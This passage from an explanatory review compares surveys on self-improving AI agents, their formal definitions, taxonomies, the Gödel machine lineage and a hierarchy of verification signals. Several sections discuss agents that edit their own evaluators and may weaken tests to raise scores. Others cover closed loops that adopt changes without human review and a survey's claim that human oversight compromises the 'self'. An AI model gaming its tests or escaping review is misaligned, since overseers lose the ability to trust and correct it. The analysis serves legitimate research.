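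The revision also adds a table that compares methods under roughly matching conditions, though Gao and colleagues warn that differences in prompts, budgets and tools still rule out a strict comparison. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, Reflexion scored 20.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 40.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Learn-by-Interact, a newer method, scored 48.0% with the same Claude model. Both models are now old, but changing the model made more than twice as much difference as changing the self-improvement method.

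Finally, the revision recommends that researchers report how self-directed an agent's learning was: who chose its tasks, where its feedback came from, and how often people intervened. None of the four dimensions (what, when, how and where) records all of this, so two agents could have the same entries even if one found its own tasks and the other got them from an engineer.

### Improvement as a search

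Fang and colleagues define self-evolving agents as autonomous systems that continuously and systematically optimise their own components by interacting with an environment. The goal is to adapt to changing conditions while preserving safety and improving performance. They say this is an aspiration and that current systems are far from it. Their survey and its formula cover a broader set of techniques for optimising agents.

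The formula is part of a loop with four components. The system inputs describe the task and may include training data. The agent system attempts the task in an environment, which returns feedback. An optimiser uses the feedback to change the agent, and the loop repeats until performance reaches a set threshold or stops improving.

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A \in S} O(A; I)$$

$A$ is a configuration of the agent, $S$ is the search space of configurations that the optimiser may consider, and $I$ is the system inputs. $O$ scores each configuration, and "arg max" selects the one with the highest score, $A^*$.

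If the billing company has three candidate prompts and two sets of tools, the search space contains six configurations, and the company can test each on 100 old invoices and keep the best. If the prompt instead has ten optional sentences, there are 1,024 possible prompts and, with the two sets of tools, 2,048 configurations. Testing them all in the same way would take more than 200,000 runs. The optimiser therefore includes both a search space and an algorithm for exploring it. GRIPS, for example, makes small edits to the prompt by deleting, swapping, paraphrasing or adding phrases.

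The July survey scores an agent on its total over a changing series of tasks, so early mistakes count. In Fang and colleagues' formula, the inputs stay the same while an optimiser searches for the best configuration, and only the chosen configuration's score counts. This suits a company that can experiment on old invoices before it releases anything, while the July survey's total suits an agent that has to learn on live ones. Fang and colleagues' definition stresses continuous adaptation, so it is odd that their formula describes a search that ends. An agent could repeat the search whenever its tasks changed, but the formula doesn't specify what it should carry over from one search to the next.

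The loop can also work on a single example. The inputs may then include the question and its known answer, and the optimiser looks for the configuration that does best on that example. Sometimes the optimiser also adds to the inputs by generating training examples when real ones are scarce.

### One agent, several agents and particular fields

Fang and colleagues sort optimisation methods first by setting (single-agent, multi-agent or domain-specific) and then, within the single-agent setting, by component. The first component is the language model's behaviour, which an optimiser can improve by training the model or by giving it more computation while it answers. Methods that add computation include generating several answers and taking a vote, or exploring a tree of possible lines of reasoning. These methods can produce better answers, but they leave the agent unchanged for the next question.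 They are even further from self-evolution than Self-Refine, which at least responds to criticism of its earlier draft.

Fang and colleagues give prompts their own category and divide it into four groups by search method. The first group edits an existing prompt, and the second has a model write new ones. The third uses "text gradients", which are written criticisms that indicate how to change a prompt. They are named after the numerical gradients used to train neural networks, though no gradient is calculated. The fourth breeds new prompts from existing ones. Fang and colleagues place Promptbreeder in this last group, recognising that it changes prompts, whereas Tao and colleagues had treated it as a source of varied tasks. They also describe its ability to rewrite its own rewriting instructions, but they don't give that ability a separate category.

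Fang and colleagues divide memory into short-term methods, which summarise or filter the model's context during a task, and long-term methods, which keep information across sessions. They divide work on tools by whether the agent gets better at using them or changes the tools themselves. For example, an agent could learn through reinforcement when to call a calculator, or it could write a better calculator. The July survey also puts both under tools, but it emphasises agents making tools, while Fang and colleagues find much more research on using existing ones.

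For groups of agents, optimisation can change the prompts, the connections between agents, both together, or the underlying models. GPTSwarm gives each possible connection a probability and uses reinforcement learning to find which connections are useful. AgentPrune removes redundant messages to save money. Prompts and connections also affect each other, since a good prompt for a reviewer is of little use if the reviewer never receives the work. To account for this, MASS tunes each agent's prompt separately, searches for a good arrangement of the agents, and then tunes all the prompts again for that arrangement.

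Training can also improve how agents work together. On tasks that require a lot of communication, OPTIMA reported a 2.8-fold gain in performance while using less than a tenth of the tokens. But Fang and colleagues cite research in which a single large model with well-written prompts matched elaborate multi-agent discussions on several reasoning benchmarks. They take this as a reason to replace hand-designed teams with teams that redesign themselves, though it could equally be a reason to use one agent.

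The domain-specific part covers biomedicine, programming, finance and law. It has the weakest connection to self-evolution, because "optimisation" here often means that researchers adapted an agent to a field. CACTUS performs better than similar agents without chemistry software, but its designers supplied that software. The lawyer agents in AgentCourt, by contrast, improve through their own activity, arguing simulated cases against each other and refining their strategies by reflecting on what happened.

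### The four stages and the Three Laws

Fang and colleagues also place self-evolving agents at the end of a four-stage history.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model Offline Pretraining | A model learns from a fixed collection of data and then stays frozen |
| Model Online Adaptation | Developers update the model after deployment, using labels, ratings or rewards |
| Multi-Agent Orchestration | Several agents exchange messages while their models stay the same |
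| Multi-Agent Self-Evolving | A group of agents revises its prompts, memory, use of tools and patterns of interaction |

The four stages are a reasonable history of what researchers have worked on, but they leave a gap as a classification. A single agent that rewrites its own notes or code doesn't fit any of them, because it does more than the first three describe and the last requires a group. Yet single-agent methods take up a large part of the survey, and the survey's feedback loop explicitly allows for one agent. The stages also combine two separate questions, how many agents there are and whether they change themselves. A table with one question along each side would have had a place for the billing agent.

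The survey's best-known feature is probably its "Three Laws of Self-Evolving AI Agents", modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first, Endure, requires agents to remain safe and stable during any modification. The second, Excel, requires them to preserve or improve their performance on existing tasks. The third, Evolve, requires them to be able to optimise their own components as tasks, environments or resources change. As in Asimov's version, earlier laws take priority over later ones, so an agent shouldn't accept a change that improves its performance but makes it unsafe.

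The laws organise only the list of open problems near the end, where unstable reward models come under Endure, the poor transfer of optimised prompts between models under Excel, and the creation of new tools under Evolve. None of the method categories (prompts, memory, tools and teams) depends on the laws.

The laws would also be hard to use as conditions for membership. Fang and colleagues observe that most optimisation methods put task scores ahead of safety constraints, so a strict reading of the first law would exclude most of the research they survey. If every modification had to preserve performance, as the second law requires, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have discarded two ancestors of its best agent. The second law would be more workable if it applied only to deployed versions, but the survey doesn't make that distinction.

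The laws are useful mainly as a statement of priorities. Endure is a reminder that an agent that was safe when its developers tested it may not be safe after twenty changes. Most current evaluations assess an agent at a single moment, so Fang and colleagues call for safety tests that continue as it changes. But the laws provide no way to tell whether an agent obeys them. They don't specify how much risk is acceptable, which old tasks the agent should repeat, or who decides.

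### The same change in two schemes

The billing agent had four possible responses to its failed test, and the two surveys would group them differently.

| Response | Gao and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the function | Context, during a task | Model behaviour, at test time |
| Write a rule about dates | Context, between tasks | Long-term memory |
| Build a date-format tool | Tools, between tasks | Tools, changing the tools themselves |
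| Retrain on thousands of attempts | Model, between tasks | Model behaviour, by training |

In the July scheme, correcting the function and writing the rule are both changes to context and differ only in timing. The August scheme groups correcting the function with retraining, because both aim to improve the model's reasoning. The July scheme is more useful for identifying which agents will behave differently tomorrow, because it classifies timing separately, though it doesn't always enforce persistence. The August scheme is probably more useful for finding a way to improve a particular component, because it separates prompts from memory and sorts the prompt methods by how they search.

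The surveys also classify groups of agents differently. Gao and colleagues treat a team as one form of architecture, so they put a single agent's workflow and a team's lines of communication in the same category. Fang and colleagues make the number of agents a main division, so they have to discuss prompts and model training separately for single agents and for teams. But their scheme has a place for training the models in a team, so a method like ReMA, which trains two agents to work together, doesn't have to count as a change of architecture.

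The August scheme merges more distinctions in feedback than anywhere else. Fang and colleagues attribute feedback to the environment, whether it comes from a compiler, a laboratory instrument or a second language model that estimates the answer's quality. Gao and colleagues separate internal from external feedback, though they classify majority voting inconsistently. Neither survey has a separate symbol for the evaluator. In the July formula, the feedback *r* guides the update and can also supply the score *U*. In the August formula, $O$ both guides the search and determines which configuration is selected. If the billing agent's tests contain a mistake, the agent will learn to reproduce it, and its score will go up.

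## A formal definition of self-improvement from July 2026

The 2025 surveys did not consistently classify agents that adapt during a task and then lose what they learned. The July 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues addresses these cases in its definition of self-improvement. A change counts only if it alters the agent, which does not include the temporary material that builds up during a task. The definition borrows a good deal from the work on self-modifying programs that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the survey's twelve authors, has done since the 1980s.

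### Weights, scaffold and temporary state

The survey describes the agent at step *t* as

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (capital sigma) for the scaffold, which consists of a prompt *p*, a memory *m*, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic *g*. The memory includes both the notes and the rules for saving and finding them.

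These are nearly the same parts that Gao and colleagues list, with one addition. The temporary execution state *X* holds whatever the agent is working with at the moment, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and the model's cached calculations. The weights and scaffold together determine a policy π (pi), which gives the probability of each possible action *a*:

$$\pi_{\theta_t, \Sigma_t}(a_t \mid X_t)$$

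The next action therefore depends on *X*, even though *X* isn't part of the agent.

Suppose SWE-agent, which repairs bugs in open-source software, spends an hour on one bug and tries two repairs that fail before a third works. By then *X* contains the 30 files it opened, two error messages and a correct diagnosis, and the agent is far better at this bug than when it started. When the task ends, the scaffold clears *X*, and SWE-agent starts the next bug with the same weights, prompt and tools as before. If that bug were identical, it could easily try the same two bad repairs again. Ren and colleagues therefore class it as a baseline that does not improve itself.

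Whether a system counts as self-improving can depend on how people run it. ChemCrow, which gives a language model a set of chemistry tools, improves itself under this definition only if its tools or its way of choosing among them changes from one task to the next.

The survey doesn't always follow its own rule. Its historical section calls revising a plan on the fly "short-horizon self-improvement" and attributes the effect to the model's cached calculations, which belong to *X*. It says Self-Refine corrects outputs only temporarily, but lists it among the methods for improving prompts. TT-SI's temporary retraining is harder to classify, because the notation puts the change in θ even though it disappears as quickly as anything in *X*. The definition works better as a test of how long a change lasts than of which symbol it belongs to.

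### From a signal to a lasting change

The central formula describes how one version of the agent leads to the next:

$$A_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(A_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t, \Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t, \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

The inner function $\mathcal{E}$ runs the agent in a context $\mathcal{C}$, such as a set of tasks or a stream of users, and produces an update signal. The scaffold Σ is a separate input because the agent may also examine it, for instance by looking for a fault in the prompt. The update operator $\mathcal{U}$ then uses the signal to make a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold. It also receives $A_{1:t}$, the history of earlier versions, so it can restore one if a change turns out badly.

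In the billing agent's case, $\mathcal{E}$ produces the error message and $\mathcal{U}$ adds the French-date rule to the memory *m*.

The formula requires the agent to produce the signal, but it doesn't specify who or what carries out $\mathcal{U}$. An engineer who edits the prompt by hand could arguably fill that role, as in the 2025 formula by Gao and colleagues. Ren and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they call the process "self-induced" and argue that reliance on human oversight compromises the "self" in self-improvement. To address this, they want researchers to report how much people intervened and in what way, which is sensible but leaves the human role out of the definition.

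### Producing training data and editing the scaffold

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can act on itself. It can do so indirectly, by producing attempts, judgements or examples that a separate training procedure uses to change the weights, or directly, by editing its own prompt, memory, tools or control code. The billing agent does so indirectly when developers retrain it on its past attempts, and directly when it writes a rule in its notes file.

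The comparison with reinforcement learning explains why the survey separates weight updates from scaffold updates. In the standard theory, an agent has a fixed set of possible actions and learns which to choose. Retraining the weights fits that description, but adding a tool gives the agent a new action, and reorganising its memory changes the information it acts on. A scaffold update can therefore change the decision problem as well as how the agent solves it.

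The survey equates indirect self-reference with changes to the weights and direct self-reference with changes to the scaffold, but the match is inexact. RLPrompt, for example, changes the scaffold by using reinforcement learning to find a prompt that scores well, but an outside procedure makes the change and the agent edits nothing. It is therefore safer to sort methods by which part changed than by type of self-reference.

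### Three signals for changing the weights

Self-generated demonstrations are examples that the model writes for its own training. For instance, Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite instructions to make them harder. Other methods break a difficult problem into simpler ones and train on those first. This can go wrong if the simpler problems omit a condition that made the original difficult.

With self-evaluation, the model learns from judgements of its answers. These take three forms:

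- Rubric feedback applies written criteria. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and ranks outputs according to a list of principles, and the rankings train a second model that supplies rewards.
- Consistency feedback rewards agreement among several answers to the same question, as TTRL does with majority voting.
- Corrective feedback consists of a criticism and a revised answer. SELF trains on both.

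Consistency is the riskiest of these signals when a model is confidently wrong. If the billing agent reads 3/4/2026 on a French invoice eight times and answers 4 March six times, a majority vote rewards those six answers and penalises the two correct ones, so training makes the mistake more common. Ren and colleagues class this signal as intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the model, which avoids the inconsistency in the survey by Gao and colleagues.

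Exploratory experience is the record of what happened when the agent acted. Agent-RLVR trains a coding model on whether its programs pass unit tests. WebRL, which trains agents to use websites, has no such tests for most tasks, so it uses a learned model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Because real websites are slow to practise on, WebEvolver trains another model to predict the page that would follow each click, and the agent practises on those predicted pages.

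The survey's labels "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" are a poor guide to reliability. It calls experience "extrinsic", which suggests an outside check, but WebEvolver's predicted pages come from a model and may show a purchase succeeding when the real site would have rejected it. Some methods in the "intrinsic" demonstrations category, meanwhile, use unit tests to filter their examples. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real systems mix signals and say they sort each method by its main one. To find out whether anything independent checked the result, a reader has to look at the individual method.

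### Four targets in the scaffold

In the formula, the scaffold consists of prompt, memory, tools and control logic. The taxonomy's targets are prompt, memory, tools and the full scaffold, so control logic has no category of its own. Methods that rearrange an agent's workflow therefore go under the full scaffold, even if they don't change its memory.

Ren and colleagues sort prompt methods by how much information the update signal carries. A score shows only how well a prompt did. OPRO gets more out of scores by showing a model many earlier prompts with their results and asking for a better one. A written criticism can explain what went wrong, and a "textual gradient" also prescribes a revision. Methods that evolve a population of prompts use scores or comparisons to choose which to keep, and one of them, GEPA, adds written criticism to guide the changes. MetaTextGrad improves the instructions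 used to write the textual gradients.

On memory, the survey covers what the agent stores, how it organises the items and how it creates, reads, updates and deletes them. Readable notes are easy to correct but take up space in the prompt, while numerical representations in the model's internal format are compact but hard to inspect. Many systems retrieve the items most similar in meaning to the current request, but these aren't always the most useful. A search for help with an invoice date could return a note about payment deadlines when the agent needs the one about French date formats.

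Tool improvement covers choosing, repairing and making tools. TOOLMAKER turns the code behind scientific papers into working tools and installs the other software they need. Tool-Star and several other systems in this category are exceptions to the survey's scheme. They learn to choose tools through fine-tuning, which changes the weights, although scaffold improvement is supposed to leave them frozen.

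Changing the full scaffold can include changing the improver. Combining the survey's formulas gives

$$\tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1} = \mathcal{I}_{\Sigma_t}(\Sigma_t; \mathcal{S}_t), \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1} & \text{if } \mathcal{V}(\tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1}) = 1 \\ \Sigma_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver and $\mathcal{S}$ is the update signal. The improver proposes a new scaffold, marked with a tilde, and the verifier $\mathcal{V}$ determines whether the agent adopts it. $\mathcal{I}$ carries the subscript $\Sigma_t$ because its code is part of the current scaffold. If the agent rewrites that code and the change passes verification, the rewritten improver makes the next proposal, but the strategy for changing the agent stays the same in the formula by Gao and colleagues.

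The Self-Taught Optimizer fits this formula well. It prompts a language model for better versions of a given program, keeps the highest-scoring one, and can take its own code as the input. ADAS fits less well because a dedicated algorithm searches for good agent designs, and the survey does not describe those designs as changing the algorithm. The survey puts both systems in the full scaffold category, which therefore includes systems whether or not they can rewrite their improver.

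Each of the two main formulas holds either the weights or the scaffold fixed, and Ren and colleagues leave updating both together to future work. Updating both is difficult because after a failure the agent would have to work out whether to edit a prompt, repair a tool or retrain. For now they recommend trying changes in the scaffold first and moving them into the weights only once they have proved stable. Even then, training tends to favour typical cases and can discard a rarely used way of recovering from an error, so they call for new safety tests after every weight update.

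### Skills as stored updates

Ren and colleagues define a skill as an update that the agent keeps and can reuse. It may be a tool, a written instruction, a memory entry, control code or a change to the weights. Skills don't get their own place in the taxonomy because the same skill could be a program in one agent and a set of instructions in another.

The survey then distinguishes skills by what they act on. An object-level skill acts on the task or the outside world, such as a routine for collecting wood in Minecraft. Calling that a stored update is a little strained, because running the routine changes the game but not the agent, but Ren and colleagues answer that the update happened when the agent acquired the routine.

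A meta-level skill acts on the agent. Suppose the billing agent has a saved procedure for learning from failed tests. It writes a rule, tries it on ten old invoices, and keeps it if the results improve. Each use of the procedure may change the agent's notes. The procedure is also part of the agent's scaffold, so the agent can edit it. If the agent finds that testing on ten invoices lets too many bad rules through, it can raise the number to fifty, which makes the test stricter for every later rule.

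In the notation, the procedure is now part of both the agent $A$ and the operator $\mathcal{U}$ that changes it, so $\mathcal{U}$ can change part of itself. This makes recursive self-improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Testing on fifty invoices takes longer, and the agent might learn fewer useful rules than before.

### The older systems behind the definition

The survey traces these ideas back several decades. One predecessor is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new ideas in fields such as number theory and chip design, and it could also revise the heuristics themselves. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that revising them was much harder than expected. When heuristics were blocks of code, simple edits almost always made them useless. After Lenat divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled fields, edits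 more often produced something meaningful. The program could also edit its own control structure, but its attempts to improve it "always resulted in bugs".

Ren and colleagues emphasise a different weakness, which Schmidhuber had pointed out in 1987. EURISKO depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive heuristics, so Lenat did much of the evaluation himself. The program's most famous success, a fleet that won a national tournament of the game Traveller in 1981, is consistent with this. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program designed the fleet from principles it had discovered, "with some help from its inventor".

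The success-story algorithm replaces that judgement with a record of results. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner that saves the old settings whenever it changes its policy. From time to time it checks whether reward has come in faster since each change. If $R(t)$ is the total reward by time *t*, and the learner changed itself at $t_1$ and $t_2$, both changes survive only if

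$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2}$$

Suppose the billing agent gets one point per correct invoice. It earns 10 points in its first 100 minutes, changes itself, earns 20 in the next 100, changes itself again, and earns 15 in the 100 after that. It has averaged 0.15 points a minute since the start, 0.175 since the first change, and 0.15 since the second. The algorithm undoes the second change because the rate since then is lower than the rate since the first. It keeps the first change because the rate since then is higher than the overall average.

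Time spent learning also counts, so a change is penalised if it takes too long to find. Learning procedures are ordinary actions in this system, so the policy can alter how it learns, much as the billing agent can edit its procedure for writing rules. The method is weak in that each change gets only one trial. If the invoices had become easier after 200 minutes, the agent might have kept a useless change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method generalises from a single experience, and they give no guarantee that rewards will keep rising.

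The Gödel machine requires a proof instead. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. It searches for a proof that rewriting itself now would be better than leaving its code alone. If it left the code alone, it could keep searching, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. With such a proof, the machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

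Under this requirement, even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore improvements that it can't prove useful. The billing agent would need to prove, from axioms about its customers, that the French-date rule would raise its expected future reward. Passing a hundred tests would not be enough unless the axioms allowed the agent to derive that proof from the test results.

Modern systems that rewrite their scaffolds, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly use tests instead of proof. This makes it riskier to let an agent edit its evaluator, because the agent may find it easier to weaken the tests than to improve itself. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the critic, their term for the evaluator, separate from whatever proposes changes. They would let the critic evolve only in restricted ways, such as by adding tests, and with human audits. These limits would stop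 the billing agent from deleting an inconvenient test, but also from deleting a mistaken one, so a person would still have to correct the tests.

Schmidhuber, an author of the survey, originated the Gödel machine, helped develop the success-story algorithm and made the criticism of EURISKO. The history is therefore partly his account of his own influence. That influence is clear in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is less clear in today's combination of a foundation model and a scaffold, which the survey says was foreshadowed by a 2015 paper by him, because a resemblance doesn't show that later researchers drew on the earlier work.

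### How Ren and colleagues rate other surveys

The survey includes a table in which its authors compare it with three earlier surveys on eight features, rating each feature as a primary concern, a secondary concern or not a focus. They give their own survey the top rating on all eight, compared with five for Fang and colleagues, four for Gao and colleagues and two for Tao and colleagues. Theirs is the only one of the four with the top rating for historical roots.

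Some of the table's ratings are debatable. It lists update signals as only a secondary concern for Gao and colleagues, who cover them at length in their discussion of how agents evolve. Ren and colleagues say that existing reviews often treat fine-tuning and scaffolds as isolated topics without a unified formal perspective, but the 2025 formula by Gao and colleagues already covers both. The newer survey adds only a separate symbol for temporary state and an improver that can be part of the agent it changes.

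## Adding the human role and the evaluator in July 2026

Ren and colleagues leave the human role out of their definition of self-improvement. The other survey of July 2026, by Chen and colleagues, uses the human role as one of its two axes. The other axis is what the system improves, and it includes the evaluator, which had no category in the earlier schemes.

### Four targets and three human roles

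The first axis has four categories:

- Deployed behaviour is anything a system improves while in use, from a single answer to its scaffold.
- Trained policy means the weights, when the model learns in a separate training phase from data or rewards it produced.
- The evaluator is the judge, test or list of criteria that defines "better" for the other three.
- The research process is the work of AI research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and discovering algorithms.

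The second axis is loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the results and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system produces, checks and adopts its own improvements without human review. The billing company could in principle use all twelve combinations:

| What improves | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Closed loop |
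|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed behaviour | An engineer approves each new rule about dates | Tests select the rules, and an engineer audits them before release | The agent writes, tests and adopts rules |
| Trained policy | People choose the solutions the model trains on | Tests choose the solutions, and engineers check the new model | The system retrains the model and puts it to work |
| Evaluator | An accountant approves each new test | A program tries new tests on old invoices, and an accountant audits the results | The agent rewrites its tests and uses them |
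| Research process | A researcher approves each experiment | Agents run experiments, and a researcher reviews the findings | Agents choose experiments and act on the results |

The evaluator category groups methods that are easy to miss in a scheme based on the agent's parts. For example, BinEval replaces a judge's overall score with yes-or-no questions, so people can see where a low score came from. CoSPlay improves a program and its tests together, because tests written by a model often share the mistakes of the code they came with.

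Deployed behaviour is a less useful category because it is so broad. It includes both Self-Refine, which keeps nothing after a task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code.

Loop closure is also hard to apply because it combines two separate questions, whether people review the changes and whether the signal comes from outside the model. Chen and colleagues say that the field moved from closed loops to human-on-the-loop methods when researchers replaced self-criticism with outside checks such as test results, and they call this a retreat from autonomy. But a coding agent that switches from self-criticism to running tests may need no more human review than before. It would be clearer to record the answers to the two questions separately.

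The human role can also depend on who runs the system. The same method has a human on the loop if a laboratory inspects every new version, but not if a company releases new versions automatically. Chen and colleagues place nearly all the literature in the middle column of the table above. This is an overall judgement rather than a count, because they count papers only by what improves.

### When the criteria can change

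The survey's central distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. A billing agent that rewrites its notes until it passes 500 fixed tests is doing bounded refinement, even if nobody reviews the notes. If it can also rewrite the tests, the improvement is open-ended, and the agent may make the tests easier.

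Changing the criteria can still be justified. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves agents together with their evaluators because a fixed benchmark may stop being a valid measure as the agents improve. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the combination of a closed loop and a changing evaluator the most consequential part of the grid.

The distinction is less clear for a system that changes its improver but keeps its tests. Suppose the billing agent rewrites its procedure for learning from failures while the 500 tests stay the same. The agent has changed how it improves, as in open-ended improvement, but its outside evaluator is still fixed.

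Chen and colleagues also describe bounded refinement as convergent, a stronger claim than their own evidence supports. They cite work by Jianzhe Lin in which coding models trained on a reliable pass-or-fail reward first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. A fixed evaluator makes this kind of collapse visible but doesn't prevent it.

### The stages in Anthropic's essay

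To describe increasing autonomy, Chen and colleagues borrow five stages from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by the company that develops Claude. The stages follow the company's own history:

| Period | How the company develops AI |
|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | People write the code and documents |
| 2023–2025 | People copy short pieces of code from chatbots |
| 2025–2026 | Coding agents write and edit code, sometimes whole files |
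| "Today" (mid-2026) | Agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents |
| "20XX?" | Agents build and train models themselves |

Anthropic's last stage, "Closing the loop", differs from the closed loop in Chen and colleagues' survey, although the survey equates them. Anthropic's stages describe how much of AI development the AI does, while loop closure describes whether people review the result. A billing agent that adopts its own rule about French dates without review is a closed loop in the survey's sense, even though it is far from able to build its successor.

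The essay mainly argues that AI had become very good at carrying out research but still needed people to choose its direction. In one recurring test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

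Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This sample favoured the AI because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was preferred only about 20% of the time.

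Anthropic also describes three possible futures, in which progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its own successors. It considered the second future the most likely, based on the evidence of mid-2026, and Chen and colleagues say nearly all the work they survey fits it. They use the essay only for framing and vocabulary, which is sensible because its evidence is mostly Anthropic's internal data about its own product.

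### What the paper counts can support

The survey covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, of which 74% date from 2026.

| Category | Papers | Share from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed behaviour | 393 | 74% |
| Trained policy | 340 | 69% |
| Evaluator | 318 | 82% |
| Research process | 139 | 76% |
| Theory, limits and safety (outside the grid) | 60 | 57% |

Chen and colleagues collected the papers from an online preprint archive in two batches. They first searched for seven themes, such as self-modifying agents and automated AI research, and kept 871 papers after removing off-topic results. The second batch added 379 papers on topics those searches had covered poorly, including evaluators, training during use, and self-play without human data. Keyword rules then sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a single annotator made corrections. About 54 papers in the second batch were only marginally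 relevant. The survey includes them in its counts but doesn't cite them as evidence.

These counts show that all four kinds of research are active, but not how the field divides its effort. The count of 318 papers on evaluators, for instance, is partly the result of a search for such papers. The 74% is also somewhat inflated because the second batch favoured recent work. Only one person categorised the papers, so there is no measure of how often a second annotator would have chosen a different category, though Chen and colleagues released every assignment for others to check.

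Some differences are large enough to hold despite these problems. Even within comparable samples, papers on deployment or training are two to three times as common as papers on automated research. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects cost and convenience as well as interest. A study of how a model revises its answers may need only paid access to the model, while automated research needs more infrastructure and longer experiments. Mathematics and coding also attract researchers because the results are easy to check. A small count may therefore mean that a topic is expensive to study. The counts are also a poor measure of influence because the median paper was only months old.

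### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues argue that a self-improvement loop can be only as good as the signal that replaces human judgement. They rank these signals in a verification hierarchy, with the most reliable first:

| Signal | What it establishes | How it could fail the billing company |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The program satisfies a formal statement | The statement requires a valid date, not the date the customer meant |
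| Tests, compilers and benchmarks | The program works on the cases tried | No test includes a German invoice |
| Learned judge | Another model approves of the result | The judge also assumes that the month comes first |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | The model agrees with itself | It is sure of the wrong date |

The signals further down are less reliable but cover more tasks. For example, a model's stated confidence is available for any output, including a short story, which a proof checker can't assess.

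According to Chen and colleagues, the methods with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the signals near the top. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on the first two kinds. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. They are right to be cautious, because a reliable evaluator makes improvement easier to demonstrate, so some of the pattern would appear even if loops with weak evaluators improved just as much.

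Chen and colleagues cite a study in which learned judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but also tended to favour longer answers and their own output. In ResearchArena, a test of automated research, reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about as high as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviews and reviews that also examined the underlying work showed that these scores were too high.

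### Models that check themselves

The best-known evidence against a model's own judgement comes from Jie Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that unaided self-correction fails. According to Chen and colleagues, it could even make answers worse. Later studies have found exceptions. Self-correction works better when the model can check its answer against explicit constraints than when it has to reconsider open-ended reasoning. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision helped mostly with fluency, style and terminology, and less with faithfulness to the original.

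Chen and colleagues say that another experiment, *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), directly measures the bottom of the hierarchy. Three small models from 2024 revised their own answers over ten rounds, in 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences had no outside help, and the other half included one outside check in round three, such as a calculation. The experiment measured how much the text changed by edit distance, scaled so that identical texts score 0. Without help, the amount of change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. After the check, it rose by 28%.

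Chen and colleagues conclude that the check restored progress, but the 28% rise was in editing, not in correct answers. The 55% fall is ambiguous, because a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. DeVilling has better evidence that the unaided models were stuck, since their accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed flat or fell slightly. But the prompts told the models not to add new information except during the outside check, so some of the repetition may have come from following that instruction. The experiment fits the hierarchy, but it is weak evidence for a general limit on what models can do alone.

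### Models that write their own skills

Skills, in the narrower sense of folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed, provide a stronger test. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark called SkillsBench, in which human-written skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points and model-written skills gave no measurable gain. *SoK* (2026), a paper on agent skills, gives the underlying figures as a rise from 24.3% to 40.6% with human-written skills and a fall of 1.3 points with model-written ones.

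A later version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between human-written and model-written skills. Human-written skills added 16.6 points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. On the three combinations where model-written skills were tested, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

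By October 2026, however, models could write better skills than people on this benchmark if they could test them. In the method described by Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, an agent studies how other agents use a skill and revises it in light of automatic tests. These were the success rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all with the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the model and revised with tests | 60.7% |
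| Written by people | 56.4% |
| None | 45.5% |
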